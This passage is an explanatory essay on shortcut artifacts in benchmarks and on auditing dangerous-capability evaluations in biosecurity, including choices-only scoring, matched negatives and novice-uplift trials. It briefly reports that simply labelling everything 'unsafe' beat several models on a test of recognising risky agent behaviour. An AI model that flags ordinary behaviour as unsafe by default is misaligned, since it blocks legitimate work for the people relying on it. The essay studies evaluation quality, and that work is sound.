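Adding more items by the same method does not dilute an artifact. Gardner and colleagues explain this with a simple model of a biased writer. Half of all possible items that contain a certain word have the answer "yes", but the writer discards a share r of those with the answer "no" because they feel unnatural. The share of "yes" among the items that remain is

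1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

If the writer discards half, two-thirds of the items with that word have the answer "yes", whether the set contains a hundred items or a million. A larger set only makes the pattern easier to find and learn.

Using many writers helps if their habits differ, because one person's preferences partly cancel another's, but it does not help with habits they share because of the instructions, such as using negatives in SNLI's false sentences. Gardner and colleagues suggest prompting writers with pictures instead of text, or giving them randomly chosen words to include.

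Balepur and colleagues recommend producing correct and wrong options in the same way, which HellaSwag's makers did not do. Using the same method removes differences in style between authors, but not differences between one author's true and false statements. YourBench used a language model to write both kinds of option, but its choices-only score was still high.

Makers of image benchmarks can place each object at several positions instead of leaving its position to the photographer. GRID did this with pasted objects, but the resulting pictures are unlike any that people take. Photographing real scenes with objects at several positions would avoid this problem but take far more work.

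### The case against complete balancing

Gardner and colleagues propose that no single word in a test of language understanding should give any information about the answer. Even "amazing" in a film review should not predict a positive verdict, because a competent reader would notice any negation or sarcasm around it.

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that this goal is both too weak and too strong. In their example of four short reviews, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each answer, so the set is balanced by Gardner and colleagues' standard. A program can still get every review right by memorising pairs of words, without learning what "not" does. Benchmark makers could also balance pairs of words, then triples and so on. But once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the text contains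 no information about the answer.

They also doubt that complete balance is desirable. When a text leaves something out, people rely on default assumptions, for instance that someone who receives a gift is pleased or that an elephant is taller than a zebra. A model could not learn these assumptions from a dataset that contradicted them as often as it confirmed them.

The argument is strongest for training data. A test does not have to teach anything, so its makers can balance it heavily as long as each item still has a correct answer that a competent reader can find. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend building large test sets instead of large training sets, and accept that balancing removes some harmful patterns. Their point about default assumptions also applies to tests, but how strongly depends on the skill being tested. A test of common sense should reward knowing how tall fridges usually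 are, but a test of whether a model can measure a fridge in a video should not.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies to Gardner and colleagues that a link between a word and the answer is not enough to make the word a shortcut. In a set of restaurant reviews, both "pizza" and "delicious" may go with positive verdicts. Changing "pizza" to "sushi" would not change the verdict, but changing "delicious" to "greasy" probably would. Only the link with "pizza" is worth removing, because it depends on what these particular reviewers like. Eisenstein also shows that words are almost never completely balanced across verdicts in natural language. Even in a toy language with three-part sentences, complete balance requires that the food be unrelated to the verdict and that exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contain a negation.

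Statistics alone cannot distinguish meaningful links from meaningless ones. In the four short reviews, the answer depends on a combination of two words because that is how negation works. In the altered SNLI items with a code word in each sentence, the answer also depends on two words together, but the link is meaningless. Eisenstein concludes that someone who knows the subject has to decide which links matter. That conclusion favours VSI-Bench's hand-written filters, which target patterns that a person has examined, over a filter that deletes whatever a classifier predicts well.

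### Comparing a repaired score with the old one

When a benchmark's makers only delete items, a tester can rescore each model's old answers on the remaining items. The difference between the old and new scores doesn't measure inflation alone, because the deleted items may also have been easier. The change in the gap between a model's scores with and without images is more informative, if it is larger than the change from deleting items at random.

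The mix of questions has to match too. VSI-Bench-Debiased lost 86% of its medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. The easy ones rose from 4% to 9% of the test, and the medium ones fell from 7% to 2%. Brown and colleagues therefore advise against using it as a direct replacement for VSI-Bench. To compare scores, a tester can score each question type separately and weight the results by the original mix, although only 54 medium relative-direction questions are left.

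A filter built from one model's mistakes lowers that model's score more than others', as with CLIP on ImageNet-Hard, so comparisons between them are unfair. Using models outside the comparison to choose the items reduces this problem, but models from the same family may share mistakes.

Changing the scoring rule makes old and new scores incomparable, even if no model has changed. A model that answers 80% of single items correctly will get both items right in only 64% of pairs if its successes within each pair are independent. To compare the two formats, a tester has to score the same answers both ways.

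## Auditing a test of dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help with serious harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and how strict its safeguards should be. A shortcut therefore matters more here than on a leaderboard, and outsiders are less likely to find it.

Some of these tests are very small. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an exploratory test in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If a model got 15 of 21 yes/no questions right, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from 50% to 86%. Many tests are also secret. Secrecy keeps the answers out of training data and hazardous details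 away from the public, but only the people who hold the items can then test models on them with the questions or images removed.

### False alarms and missed dangers

An inflated score can make a developer restrict a harmless model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and that harmless requests sometimes triggered them. Inflation can also make a working safeguard look broken. For example, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on filtered data, but hints in WMDP's answer options made those models seem to know more hazardous biology than they did.

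Underestimates can lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The developer can still tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Some evaluators would rather overestimate dangerous capabilities than underestimate them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recounts that until recently companies could help to rule out risks by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. Inflated scores make that argument safer, because a model that does worse than experts even with hints is unlikely to match them without hints. Another reason to overestimate is that users may find better prompts and tools after release, and safeguards take months to develop.

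But this reasoning works only while scores are low. According to METR, models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks. A test that inflates scores will then give the same warning about nearly every new model, and it will not show which safeguards work. Inflation can also understate the risk, because if human experts pick up more of the hints than the model does, their baseline rises and the model looks less capable by comparison.

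Evaluators can put the caution into the decision instead of the measurement. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, M the cost of releasing a dangerous model and R the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost when pM > (1 − p)R, which is the same as

p > R / (M + R)

If missing a danger is 19 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the developer should restrict any model with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous. That threshold already includes the extra caution, so leaving the score inflated would add caution a second time, by an unknown amount.

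### The audit, step by step

1. **Write down the real-world claim.** *EvalSafetyGap* asks authors to state how they mean readers to interpret a score, which population it covers, how they ran the test and what decision it will inform. "This model knows what a virologist knows" is a different claim from "this model would help a novice succeed in a laboratory".
2. **List everything the test supplies that an attacker would have to find.** This may include the right question, a short list of answers, the relevant paper or the knowledge that a solution exists. Also list anything the test takes away. ProtocolQA, a biology test, puts artificial errors into published laboratory protocols and asks models to spot them. Epoch AI points out that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.
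3. **Measure the score with each necessary part withheld.** Run the test without the questions, then without the images, using several models and prompts. Use the highest score as the estimate of what shortcuts can achieve.
4. **Add matched negatives.** For code, include the repaired version of each flawed function, which exposed the false alarms in the FreeBSD case. For a knowledge question, change a detail so that a different option becomes correct.
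5. **Widen the frame in steps.** Remove the answer options, then the supplied document, then the assurance that there is something to find. Change one thing at a time so that each drop in the score is easier to explain.
6. **Recompute the result with the shortcut floor.**
7. **Report the original and corrected scores, both with their uncertainty.**

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* shows why the second step matters. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks, with or without access to language models. The models helped on seven of the eight. On the other, a virology design task, novices scored 53% with the models and 58% without them. All the novices had received the published paper that described the method, so they didn't have to search for it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this "framing" hid the help a model might otherwise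 have given. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, both of which may have contributed to the result.

### The audit on a 300-question test

Suppose a developer has a secret test of 300 four-option questions about hazardous biology, and strengthens a model's safeguards if the model knows at least 60% of the answers. The model scores 71% on the full test. When it sees only the answer options, it scores 38%, with a 95% interval of about 32.5% to 43.5%. The whole interval lies above the 25% expected from guessing, so the options almost certainly contain hints.

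The 38% already includes lucky guesses, so it can be used directly as the shortcut floor. Correcting for chance alone gives (0.71 − 0.25)/0.75, or 61%, while correcting for the floor gives (0.71 − 0.38)/0.62, or 53%.

The developer also tests a copy of the model that it has trained to forget the subject. This copy scores 41% on the full test and 38% on the options alone. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

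| Model | Full score | Corrected for chance | Corrected for the shortcut floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71% (66 to 76) | 61% (54 to 68) | 53% (44 to 62) |
| Trained to forget | 41% (35 to 47) | 21% (14 to 29) | 5% (−7 to 17) |

The intervals in the last column treat the full score and the choices-only score as independent. Both scores come from the same questions, so repeatedly resampling whole questions would give more accurate intervals.

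Correcting for the floor changes the conclusion about the original model from just over the line to probably under it, though the test is inconclusive. Stronger safeguards may still be justified if missing a danger would cause serious harm. The conclusion about the other model changes more. Correcting only for chance suggests that about a third of the original knowledge survived the training, so the safeguard seems only partly effective. After correction for the floor, there is no clear evidence that any knowledge survived, although the model might still know as many as 17% of the answers, about a third of the original model's 53%.

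The developer could also overcorrect, because part of a model's choices-only score may come from real knowledge, as probably happened with WMDP. If half of the 13 points above chance came from such knowledge, the floor would be 31.5% and the estimate for the original model would rise to 58%. Deleting every question that the model answered from the options alone would carry the same risk.

The developer could also check with matched negatives, editing each question so that a different option becomes correct while the options stay the same. The old hints then point to a wrong answer. A model that knows 53% of the answers, and otherwise follows hints or guesses, would score about 63% on the edited questions. A model that knows 61% and never uses hints would still score 71%. These scores differ by about 24 questions if the developer edits all 300, but by only five if it edits 60, which would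 be too few to tell the two explanations apart.

### Trials with novices

Even a carefully corrected written test can't show whether a person could use a model's answers in a laboratory. To test this directly, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on tasks modeled on the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The language models had no safety classifiers, which are programs that block hazardous requests.

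Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the first rate to the second has a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with the models helping participants a lot, making no difference or hindering them. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without. At the low rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

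Other results favour the models slightly. People who had access to them were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

The benefit looked much larger in the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used written and computer-based tasks. Novices with models were reportedly 4.16 times as accurate as those without, but that figure is an odds ratio. Average accuracy rose roughly 3.4 times, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks practical questions about laboratory problems, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts who could use the internet but not the models scored 22.2%.

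Both studies used models from 2025, some of them the same. The gap between their results shows that a large gain on written questions need not bring a comparable gain in the laboratory. It does not measure how much framing inflates VCT scores, because the studies had different participants and tasks. The written questions describe the problem in an expert's terms, whereas a novice in the laboratory first has to notice that something is wrong and describe it well enough for a model to help. Hong and colleagues also found that 40% of participants with access to the models never uploaded an image.

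The models themselves caused some of the failures. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the transcripts and lab notebooks from one task. Participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a supplied set, which takes no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as requesting the right ones, but many had asked for several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 succeeded.

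The success rate at the laboratory bench could therefore be as high as 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. The rate might be lower for people who did not choose the right fragments, because those who did may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes behind these failures, so the trial may understate how much the models of late 2026 would help. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against relying on laboratory inexperience as a protection.

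A trial's framing also affects its result. Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But the participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and a determined attacker might become far more skilled. These differences bias the result in opposite directions.

Trials are also slow. METR notes that four new leading models came out while this one was running. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports a similar delay in medicine, where the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. METR suggests running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers rely on in between. It puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million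 for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests that includes ProtocolQA.

### What evaluators publish

Some reports do the first step well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that VCT does not directly assess whether a model is willing to help with harm, whether an experiment would succeed or how much a user's performance would improve. This is better than usual for benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that in the review by Bean and colleagues, more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of the skill or none, and slightly under half had no evidence or argument that they measured it.

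The claim a test supports also has to stay relevant to the decision being made. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The assessment therefore focuses on whether the model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. A test of whether a model helps novices provides little evidence about either.

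Evaluators commonly take precautions against underestimating a model's capabilities. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes prompts that tell the model to act as an expert virologist and brainstorm before answering. It also describes running parts of LAB-Bench with and without tools. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, an independent biosecurity group, covers versions of the model with some or all of the biological safeguards removed. It excludes refused questions from the benchmark scores and states that these scores therefore do not describe the help available to ordinary users.

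SecureBio also compared the original VCT with VCT-v2, which it describes as more resistant to shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both, and the expert baseline on the original is 21.6%. The matching scores are encouraging, since a model that relied heavily on hints should do worse on VCT-v2. They aren't conclusive, because the new questions might be easier in other ways. A choices-only score for each version would help to settle whether the model relied heavily on hints.

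VCT's format makes guessing difficult but does not remove hints in the wording. A model has to pick out every true statement from a list. With five statements, marking at random gets them all right about 3% of the time. If the wording alone let a model judge each statement with 70% accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right 17% of the time.

Evaluators also increasingly use tests with a wider frame. The biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) include an open-ended version of ProtocolQA. OpenAI built another test, BioBasicsBench, from raw data because benchmarks based on images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test in which agents must recreate published tools from limited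 information. Anthropic has run trials with people. Participants in a virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures with Claude Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card.

Official guidance covers the statistics of benchmarks better than their framing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, sought comments in early 2026 on draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations. A separate NIST report uses results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks to show how statistical models can estimate the uncertainty of a score and the difficulty of each item. The best-practice guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes evaluation design and the interpretation of results, the two stages at which an evaluator would look for framing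 artifacts.

Matched negatives matter for tests of safety as well as danger. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that always answering "unsafe" beat five models on R-Judge, a test of whether models recognise risky behaviour by AI agents. It proposes publishing how many "safe" and "unsafe" answers were right and wrong, which would expose a model that labels everything unsafe.

Published reports thus often include stated limitations, expert baselines, strong prompts and tests with safeguards removed. They much less often include choices-only scores, matched negatives for knowledge questions, full lists of what a test supplies or scores corrected for the shortcut floor. Laboratories may do some of this privately, but the public tools don't do it automatically. For example, Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, the UK AI Security Institute's public version of the benchmark, calculates plain accuracy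 and offers no task settings, so a tester has to build a choices-only version separately.

Evaluators have little time to test a model before its release. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on November 13. But evaluators can do much of the audit before they get access to a new model. They can list what the test supplies, write matched negatives and use older models to look for hints in the answer options, leaving only the final runs for the testing period.
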